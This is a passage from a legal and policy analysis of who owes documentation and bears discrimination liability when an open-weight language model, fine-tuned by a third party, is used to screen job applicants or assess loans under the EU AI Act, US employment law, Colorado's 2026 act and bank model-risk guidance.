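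Under this test B could well be a provider. B's training examples are CVs and the scores recruiters gave them, and if the recruiters marked people down for career gaps, a competent scan should find that. As a provider, B would have to describe its data, at least in the public summary that open-source providers must also publish. C would then have a better chance of finding out whether the pattern in its rankings came from B.

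### Coverage against certainty

The Commission's guidelines could in theory cover low-compute changes, since the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a model that has learned to mark down career gaps can do the same things as before, and a hiring bias at the companies that use B's version is unlikely to count as systemic. Hacker and Holweg's test would include this change because, for the ordinary duties, it counts any risk relevant under the Act.

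Lowering the threshold would not help either. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning toward frontier-model compute thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If regulators used the same figure for provider status, B's billion-token job would still need more than 350 times as much compute to qualify.

Measuring behaviour directly is more promising, though it depends on what one measures. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare two methods. One measures a model's broad capabilities before and after the change, and the other compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. The researchers prefer the first for general-purpose models, but it could easily miss B's change,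 because a model can become unfair to applicants with career gaps without getting better or worse at reasoning. The second could detect the change if the questions covered hiring. The researchers set no threshold for either method because they regard that as a policy decision.

Hacker and Holweg's test is easier to carry out than either, but much of it depends on judgement. B can quickly calculate its compute, and an authority that has the training records can check the answer. But two careful reviewers could disagree about whether biased CV scores amount to a "major risk". B would also be judging its own data, and it would have a good reason not to look closely, since finding a problem would make it a provider. Outsiders could not tell a firm that never did the scan from one that did it and found nothing.

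The legal basis is also uncertain. Hacker and Holweg rely on an analogy with Article 25 and on recital 109, but accept that other readings are possible. They acknowledge that legislators limited Article 25 to high-risk systems, which suggests that the legislators meant model duties to fall mainly on the original developers.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, favour starting with rules for the original developers and adding targeted duties for modifiers if those rules prove insufficient. They note that modifiers are numerous and may know too little about the base model to assess what they have changed. But one measure they suggest for original developers is restricting modifications, which A can hardly do once others have downloaded its weights.

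For hiring and credit, making B a model provider would add less protection than it seems to, because C will have to test its system for bias under the high-risk rules either way. Hacker and Holweg themselves would rely on those rules for a custom chatbot that evaluates CVs. But C lacks information about B's examples. Making B a provider would add more for uses like car insurance, where no high-risk rules apply.

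Hacker and Holweg also suggest a lighter regime for future legislation, in which someone who makes a minor modification would analyse the consequences internally and document the change, without any testing before release. This seems to suit B better than full provider status, because B would face milder consequences for misjudging the risk. As they describe it, though, B would not have to show the document to C.

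## What does the developer of open weights still owe?

B, the fine-tuner, usually trains too little to become the provider of a model. If anyone owes C an account of the base model, it is therefore A. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for the provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
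- give companies that build the model into their systems enough information to understand it and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights-holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

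### What an open-source release removes

If A publishes the weights under a qualifying open-source licence, it does not have to keep the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on its model. If A is outside the EU, Article 54 also exempts it from appointing a representative there, so C may have nobody in the EU to write to. A must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission reasons that public weights and usage information make a model transparent but reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright.

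C mainly loses the information for builders, since the technical documentation goes only to authorities. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum content, starting with a general description of the model. This information is meant to help companies like C comply with the Act, but the exemption removes the duty to provide it even if C is building a high-risk system.

To qualify for the exemption, A still has to publish documentation, which the Commission expects to cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical instructions for building it into a system. A should therefore lose the exemption if its model card leaves out the limitations. The guidelines describe no prior approval, though, so A decides for itself whether its card is good enough.

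The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, when it and the national authorities started enforcing the Act more widely (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). It can request information, test a model, demand its recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An open-source developer still has to cooperate. C can also file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office, for example if A has published no training summary. C may have to wait if the model is older, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. For these models, developers can also omit training data details that are no longer available or too burdensome to retrieve, if they disclose and justify the omission.

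Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption. By the Commission's formula, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The developer of the larger model therefore owes C the builders' information, however open the licence is. C has a right to more documents about this model, which is also harder for C to run on its own machines.

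### Which licences qualify

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence counts as free and open-source only if anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may require users to credit the developer or to keep the same terms if they redistribute the model. It does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or restricts use above a certain number of users. These tests apply only to the AI Act, and product liability law has its own open-source exclusion.

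The developer must not charge for the model indirectly either. The Commission counts it as monetisation if a developer:

- lets academics use the model for free but charges companies;
- offers the model only on its own site, behind a fee or advertisements;
- sells support without which the model does not work;
- collects users' personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for security.

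Optional paid support does not count, so A could sell C a support contract and keep the exemption.

Meta probably cannot use the exemption for models under its Llama licence, even though people can download them for free, because the licence's user threshold closely matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, which qualifies. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 is less clear. It is the MIT licence with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. The Commission rejects restrictions that depend on the number of users but accepts a duty to credit the developer. Moonshot's licence probably qualifies because it asks only for credit.

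A licence that excludes the EU would not qualify for the exemption, because it denies some people the right to use the model. If A excludes the EU, the employer in Lyon becomes the model's provider. The employer probably could not claim the exemption, so it would have to produce technical documentation for a model it had no part in training.

### Help from an earlier provider

C may also have a claim to information under Article 25, in the Act's rules on high-risk systems. If C becomes the provider of an existing system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it or giving it a high-risk purpose, the earlier provider has to help. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, has specified what this help includes:

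- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) puts the maximum fine for high-risk breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

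The earlier provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. For a general chat application, this exception could leave C with almost no help. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor that does not exclude high-risk uses is already the provider, and C is only a deployer. If the vendor excludes those uses, C becomes the provider, but the exclusion normally also releases the vendor from helping.

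C has a better claim if the system was high-risk from the start, for example if B commercially released a complete ranking tool and C substantially modified it. B could then hardly argue that it never meant the tool to be high-risk. A has no such duty in either case, because it released a model, not a system.

### How would C sign anything with A?

Article 25(4) does cover A. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this list by name. Suppliers of openly licensed tools and components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. C therefore needs no agreement for an open-source program that extracts text from CVs, but needs one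 for the open-weight model that ranks them.

Under this wording, B has to sign as well, because its fine-tuned model can presumably still do most of what the base model could. The duty applies to whoever supplies the model, even if B is not the model's provider under Article 53. An agreement with B might be more useful to C than one with A, because B has the CVs and the recruiters' scores.

Even if C can trace A and B, neither has much reason to reply to a letter. The licence itself is a written text, but a permissive one promises no information. There are a few ways around this:

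- A could publish standard terms next to the weights, stating what it will provide for high-risk uses. The AI Office may draft voluntary model terms, which would have to be free of charge.
- C could buy optional support from A, if A sells it, and put the information duties into that contract.
- C could rent the same open weights from a cloud company, which would sign a contract but may know no more about the training than C does.

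C cannot ignore the problem, because the duty to agree falls on both sides and the Omnibus also made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines. From December 2027, an authority could in theory fine C for not having an agreement that A refused to discuss. Fining A would be harder if A is in another country and, under the open-source exemption, does not need a representative in the EU.

Article 53(2) exempts A from writing the information that would help builders comply, but Article 25(4) requires A to agree on providing information for the same purpose. The two can be reconciled, because the Article 53 information is a document that A prepares in advance for every builder, while Article 25(4) covers only high-risk systems and only what a particular provider needs. The legislators also seem to have intended this, since they rewrote paragraph 4 in 2026 and still left general-purpose models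 out of the open-source exception. In practice, though, the two duties overlap. If a thousand employers and lenders built on A's weights, A would have to negotiate a thousand agreements or prepare one standard document, much like the one Article 53(2) lets it skip.

### A duty only where there is a contract

Schnurr (2026) proposes a narrower duty in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another paper for CERRE. A supplier would have responsibilities under Article 25(4) only if it had a direct contract with the provider of the high-risk system and that contract concerned the system. Information would pass along the chain of contracts, with each company asking its own supplier.

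His main reason is that a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier that it cannot identify, or that does not know its product is in use. He also notes that recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests a direct link between the company and the supplier. A broader duty might spread high-risk obligations to ordinary digital services, and some suppliers might stop serving high-risk customers, including in medicine.

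This makes sense for the commercial chains in his examples, such as a hiring tool built on one company's chat system, which runs on another company's model. But in the example of A, B and C there are no contracts, so C would have no claim against B, B would have none against A, and nobody would have to pass on any information. C would be somewhat safer, since an authority could not fine it for lacking an agreement that nobody had to sign, but it would still have to meet all the other high-risk requirements without the information.

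The proposal also fits the text poorly. If suppliers owed nothing without a contract, most people who give components away would owe nothing anyway, so the legislators would have had little reason to write an open-source exception and even less reason to exclude general-purpose models from it. Microsoft, which also contributed to this CERRE series, would benefit from a narrow duty.

If a contract does exist, Schnurr's standard is fairly generous to C. The supplier would have to provide at least the relevant information that C "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means". The more an input affects the risks of the finished system, the more C could ask for. In a CV-ranking tool the model does most of the ranking, so C could ask for a lot.

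### Can A just forbid high-risk uses?

A might try to avoid Article 25(4) by banning high-risk uses in its licence. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one for earlier providers of systems, but Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The ban would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the system and had accepted the high-risk use, for instance by marketing its model for hiring.

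It is less clear whether A could include such a ban and still count as open-source. Paragraph 80 of the Commission's guidelines allows no restrictions on use except those that ensure credit and sharing under comparable terms. But paragraph 84 lets a licensor exclude applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The exclusion must be proportionate, rest on objective criteria and not unfairly target particular kinds of users. Paragraph 84 is best read as an exception to paragraph 80, because paragraph 84 would otherwise have no effect.

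A ban on ranking job applicants would probably pass, since the Act treats hiring tools as a risk to fundamental rights. A ban on use by employers probably would not, because it targets a type of user. A ban on all high-risk uses is harder to judge. It is objective and easy to state, but it would also stop a hospital from using a triage tool even if the hospital had tested it thoroughly and met every requirement, so a court might find the ban disproportionate.

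If a general ban is acceptable and Schnurr's reading prevails, A could avoid both duties with one sentence in the licence. A would not owe the builders' information because the model is open-source, or an agreement because it has forbidden the use. C would be breaching the licence, and its own compliance file would show it. Few developers seem to have tried this. Apache 2.0 and MIT contain no such ban, and most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had no use policy.

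### What C can put in its file

Paul and Nandy suggest that a company building on somebody else's model should check that the developer has published a training summary, and document only what it controls itself, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents its system looks up. If regulators accept this, C would not have to account for A's training text. But Paul and Nandy assume that the company did its own fine-tuning, whereas C relies on B's. A's summary does not cover the CVs B used, B owes no summary because it trained too little, and C has never seen them. Unless B shares them, C can close this gap only by dropping B's version and fine-tuning A's base model itself.

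C can replace some of the other missing documents by testing. To look for bias, Paul and Nandy repeat a request with one demographic attribute changed and check whether the answers differ significantly on eight measures. C could submit the same CV with and without a career gap and compare the rankings. The Act does not say what level of accuracy or robustness is "appropriate", so Paul and Nandy have the company choose a threshold, justify it and record it with the result. In two company deployments, their automated checks found everything that a manual expert audit found, with about 75% less audit work, but the sample is small and they were testing their own tool.

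The table shows the main contents of C's file, based largely on Schnurr's list of what suppliers might need to share. It covers the case where C runs the model on its own machines.

| What C's file needs | What A and B usually publish | What C can rebuild by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that the developers found, and what they did about them | A general description and some limitations; a mention of bias in about a third of cases | The risks in C's own use, but not what A or B already knew |
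| Origin, quality and gaps of the training data | A's training summary, if there is one; usually little about B's examples | Almost nothing, though C can document its own prompts and data |
| Accuracy, including for different groups of applicants | Scores on general tests, often only for the base model | Most of it, using C's own past applications |
| Bias checks | Rarely anything specific to hiring | Whether the ranking is biased, but not who caused it |
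| Robustness and security weaknesses | Some known limitations | How the system handles the attacks C thinks of, such as instructions hidden in a CV |
| Logs of the system's operation | Nothing, and C needs nothing from them | No testing needed, as C can record everything itself |
| Updates, and incidents in other systems that use the model | New versions on the hub, but no incident notices | Only C's own incidents |

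## Who answers when an open-weight model screens job applicants?

If C hires in the United States, it doesn't need a conformity file before it ranks applicants, but it can be sued over the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) covers age from forty upwards, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability. All three apply to the employer first, and none excuses an employer because someone else supplied the software.

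### Discrimination without intent

An applicant does not have to prove that C meant to reject women, and it probably didn't. Under disparate impact theory, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but screens out one protected group much more than another, unless it shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

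The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's pass rate at a selection step is treated as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to C, and the tool shortlists 120 of the men and 63 of the women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so women pass at 70% of the men's rate and C fails the check. A small group of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, so courts also look at statistical significance. With C's numbers, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

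C could not defend the shortlist by favouring women at the interview stage. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge one discriminatory step even if the final results are balanced.

Not having a vendor will hurt C most when it has to prove business necessity. C must show that the traits the model ranks highly are related to doing the job well, and it may not know what those traits are. A company that sells hiring tests can often supply a validation study, whereas A and B published only a model card. C could run its own study by comparing past rankings with later job performance, but it has performance records only for the people it hired.

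Federal agencies have become less likely to bring such cases. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Neither step changed Title VII, which still includes disparate impact, so applicants can bring these cases themselves.

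### Suing the toolmaker

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. His case relies on Title VII's definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act have similar wording.

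In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the agent theory. Workday's software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin contrasted it with a spreadsheet that sorts workers by birthdate and filters out everyone over forty. Its maker would not be an agent, because the employer would still make the decision.

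In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which other applicants over forty can join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer, but according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin found that using Workday's recommendation system was itself a common policy.

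In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She relied on Raines v. U.S. Healthworks, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Under Raines, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin also kept a disability claim alleging that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). C noticed the same pattern in its own rankings.

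No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, saying its software looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years, when a judge will decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Workday also argues that the ADEA gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, the 7th and 11th Circuits, have ruled the same way. If C is in Chicago or Atlanta, an older applicant may therefore have no such federal claim against C either.

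California has since written the agent theory into its employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025. The regulations define an agent as anyone "acting on behalf of an employer, directly or indirectly" to carry out a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang takes it to be, because the lawyers had good reason to adopt the wording of a judge who had just ruled for them, and California finished its regulations after her order.

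### Does publishing weights make A or B an agent?

Chang thinks that if a publisher releases weights and an employer runs them itself, only the employer is liable, because it has delegated nothing to the publisher. No court seems to have ruled on the point, but Chang's view follows fairly directly from the common-law test for agency. Under that test, the employer must agree that someone will act for it, and that person must act on its behalf, remain subject to its control, and accept the role or perform the service. The publisher has never heard of the employer and does nothing for it after uploading the weights. The employer can switch the model off or change its instructions, but this gives it no control over the publisher.

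B is a slightly harder case. Lin's reasoning relies heavily on what the software does, and B's model, as Workday's allegedly does, ranks people by a standard the employer did not set. A lawyer for a rejected applicant might add that the word "indirectly" in California's regulation should cover a firm that builds a recruiter's judgement into a model and gives it away. But B would still have to be acting on an employer's behalf to be covered, and it was acting on its own. Workday also runs the screening for its customers every day, whereas B's involvement ended when it uploaded the weights.

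If C paid B to fine-tune a model on C's past hires and keep it running, B would be much more like Workday. If B only delivered the weights, it would be somewhere between Workday and the maker of the spreadsheet. A company that rents out computers running A's model is probably not an agent if C writes the prompts and decides what to do with the answers. Chang draws a similar distinction from Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in 2025. A journalist had chosen the prompt, read the answer and recognised that it was false, so by Chang's test he still made the decision.

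An applicant may therefore have two companies to sue if C uses a hosted screening service, but only one if C runs the same kind of model itself. Chang argues that agent liability would not cripple software vendors because they can divide the cost with employers by contract, as Workday already does with its more than ten thousand customers. C has no such contract with B, so C pays the whole cost unless some other law lets it recover from B.

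### Two laws that bind only the employer

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

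The auditor calculates much the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so C could publish its 70% and keep using the tool, though any lawyer who wanted to sue could use the figure. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but C has to find and pay the auditor itself. It cannot use its own staff, because nobody who helped to develop or use the tool counts as independent. An audit of A's base model would not help, since that model has no instructions for ranking C's applicants.

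The law only covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule the human conclusion. C could fall outside the law by giving the score a modest weight, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether its recruiters did so.

Illinois also puts the duty on the employer. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in hiring with a discriminatory effect, to use zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits, or to use AI in hiring without giving notice. The Act does not require C to test the model beforehand, but C cannot defend itself by blaming B's training examples, because the rule depends on the tool's effect.

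### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado comes closest to dividing duties along the chain from A to C. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced a 2024 law that would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new act relies mainly on disclosure and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, insurance, housing or health care.

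Colorado's act defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who uses covered technology in such a decision. A developer is anyone doing business there who makes or offers covered technology, makes a component intended for it, or deliberately changes other technology so that it becomes covered. C did the last of these when it turned a general model into a hiring tool, but the act does not count a company as a developer if it develops a system for internal purposes and does not make it available to others for such decisions. C is therefore only a deployer in Colorado, whereas the EU would treat it as both provider and deployer.

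| Party | Role in Colorado | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, which published a general model | Probably none | It did not design the model for consequential decisions, and the act excludes component makers who do not know that their component has become part of a covered system |
| B, whose model card says that its weights rank applicants | Developer, if it does business in Colorado | It made a component that it documented for use in hiring |
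| C, which runs the tool for its own hiring | Deployer | The exclusion for internal use |
| A consultancy that builds the tool for C | Developer | It supplies a covered system |

The act has no exemption for open-source or general-purpose models, although A does not seem to need one. It does exclude technology that chats with consumers, if nobody markets it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output in them. Most popular open-weight models have no use policy, so their developers could not rely on that exclusion, but the act's other limits should normally be enough.

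B trained too little to become a model provider in the EU, but its position in Colorado is quite different. A developer there has to tell deployers the system's purpose, known harmful uses, limitations and, "to the extent known", the categories of data used to train it. C could therefore be entitled in Denver to a description of B's training data that it might struggle to get in Lyon.

The disclosure duties apply only if B marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the model for such decisions. A model card that promotes the weights for ranking applicants probably meets this condition, and B also configured the model for ranking by training it. But the act does not define "doing business in Colorado", and a foreign firm that uploads a free file may not meet that test. B must also notify each deployer of material updates. Public release notes suffice only if B tells each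 deployer directly that they exist, which it can do only if people must register before downloading.

The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, proposed more detailed rules in August 2026. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would add the role of midstream developer, for a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product and supplies that product to others. Such a company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the upstream developer's documents and pass them on. The department gives the example of a company that has integrated third-party language models into an application. This duty would not help C much, because A owes no documents if its general model falls outside the act, so the midstream developer may have none to pass on.

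### What C would tell a rejected applicant

C must clearly notify applicants before using the tool. If it rejects someone, it has thirty days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The rejected applicant can ask C to correct factual errors in her data, though not the score itself, and to have a person reconsider the decision where this is commercially reasonable. C must also tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and what data it used, but only as far as the developer has given C the necessary information. If B sent nothing, she might not get that part of the explanation from either B or C.

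The August draft would require C to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose her score, and identify any inference behind it. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough. A language model will give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what determined the score, so C would have to test the model to find out. The act also requires that the human reviewer have access to enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft would bar the reviewer from using automated decision technology to do the review.

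All this depends on whether the ranking "materially influences" the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two tests. One would exempt a ranking only if its effect was trivial. The other would exempt it if it was not a substantial factor, for example because a qualified recruiter reached the decision mainly from other evidence. Both presume influence when a tool ranks a person, the ranking is seen by the decision-maker or filters what they see, and the outcome matches the ranking. If C's recruiters read only the top 20 of 500 CVs, C could hardly rebut that presumption for the other 480 under either test. The choice between the tests matters more to an employer whose recruiters read every CV and glance at the score.

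### Dividing the fault

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue. But it does affect discrimination suits under existing Colorado law, where courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the decision. If C used B's ranking model to rank applicants, that would meet the condition about intended use. If C used it to decide whom to dismiss, B could argue that it had never offered the model for that purpose.

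The act does not require B to be C's agent, so it offers the most direct way under American law to hold a fine-tuner liable. It is still uncertain how far it would make B liable. B could argue that Colorado's discrimination law mainly binds employers, and that the act cannot have made B a defendant because it creates no new right to sue. The applicant would answer that the act says a developer "may be held liable" in such a suit, which would mean little if no developer ever could be.

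Suppose a court awards the applicant $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to B for its biased scores and 30% to C. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole sum from either of them. The act does not create such liability beyond what existing law allows, so C might owe her only $30,000. She would then have to collect the other $70,000 from B, who is known only by a user name on a hub. If she couldn't, she would lose $70,000 because C chose to download B's model, while C would pay $30,000.

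Contracts can shift little of this liability, because the act voids terms between developers and deployers that protect either from liability for its own discrimination. B could not sell C a promise to cover C's liability for unlawful rankings, although C may still buy insurance. A developer that has met its disclosure duties may, however, accept such protection for uses it never intended. The ban might affect the liability disclaimer in B's permissive licence, because the ban covers any contract between the two that has the effect of holding one of them harmless. But a court might decide that the disclaimer only limits C's claims against B and does not affect B's liability to applicants.

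### Credit, care and the courts

The act treats lenders and hospitals more lightly than ordinary employers. A lender that sends the notices required by federal credit law does not need to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal notice includes what Colorado requires. Health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and a fuller explanation if a tool decides who qualifies for financial assistance. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. If C is a hospital, its triage tool may be exempt from most duties while its tool for hiring nurses is not. The hospital exemption does not cover the section on dividing fault, so that section may still apply if a patient sues for discrimination.

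The attorney general may not be able to enforce the act when it takes effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 law, arguing that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated free speech, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April 2026 the court barred the state from enforcing that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, over violations that occur up to fourteen days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Sources disagree about when xAI must file that request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) put the deadline at 11 June, four weeks after the new act, but its quotation from the order omits words that tie the deadline to the final adoption of the rules. Proskauer quotes those words, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reads the deadline the same way.

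If that is right, the pause could last well into 2027. The state held its hearing on the rules on 26 October 2026, and the act requires it to adopt them by 1 January. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, an interim draft kept that date as the start, and the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. The pause restrains only the attorney general, so the rule on dividing fault should apply in private suits from January.

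### When the employer does its own screening

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives applicants protections they can use without proving discrimination. It regulates consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, usually for a fee, to supply reports to others. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the agency, which normally has thirty days to investigate.

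In January 2026 job seekers sued the screening company Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, arguing that the "match score" it gives each candidate is a consumer report (ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026)). They also allege that Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media, and that applicants could not correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026)). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse what candidates give them (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

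Whatever happens to Eightfold, its argument fits C much better. C runs the model on its own machines to rank CVs that applicants sent it. It is very unlikely to be a consumer reporting agency, because it doesn't supply the ranking or any other report to others. B is not one either, since it published a file and has never evaluated any of C's applicants. If C bought a background report and fed it to the model, the act would still apply, but only to that report. The act might also apply to C's ranking if C were a staffing agency that sold its scores to other employers.

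If the plaintiffs win against Eightfold, applicants would have to give permission for a hosted match score, and they could get a copy and dispute it. C could produce the same score without giving applicants any of these rights, so employers would have a reason to bring their screening in-house. If Eightfold wins, applicants have none of these rights whether the score is hosted or produced by C, so they lose nothing when C produces it.

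Colorado's act narrows the gap because its rights to an explanation and to corrections do not depend on who runs the model. Suppose C's model, in a state without such a law, misreads a date on a CV and wrongly reports a ten-year career gap. Unless the mistake is part of a pattern that affects a protected group, the applicant probably has no right to see the ranking or have the error corrected, and she may never learn why C rejected her.

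## Who answers when a lender or bank runs its own open-weight model?

If C lends money instead of hiring, American federal law does require it to tell applicants why it turned them down. If C is a bank, supervisors may also examine how it chose and tested the model. Their guidance on this is older than open-weight language models, but it has always covered models that a bank did not build and cannot see inside.

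### Checking a model somebody else built

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. It advised banks to validate their models in three ways:

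- examine the design, the data and the assumptions, known as conceptual soundness;
- monitor whether the model keeps working as customers and markets change;
- compare its predictions with what later happened, known as outcomes analysis.

Banks also needed "effective challenge", a critical review by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to get the model changed.

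C can do the outcomes analysis without A's help. Suppose C's model puts a thousand borrowers in a group and predicts that 4% will default. If 70 default instead of 40, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and C should recalibrate the model or stop using it. But as with hiring, C can make this comparison only for the people it accepted.

Testing a language model on old loans can also make it seem better at predicting defaults than it will be on new loans. For example, C might test the model on loans it made in 2019, but A's training text may include accounts of the pandemic and the businesses that closed. C can't rule this out, because A has not published the text.

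The 2011 guidance also covered models bought from vendors. A bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor of how it had developed and tested the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs or comparing the results with another model's. C can test the weights directly but has nobody to ask for the development evidence.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps validation and effective challenge but is looser in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank can adjust its checks to a model's purpose and how much business depends on it. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the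 guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the agencies narrowed the definition of a model and simplified what they expect of banks that validate vendors' models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

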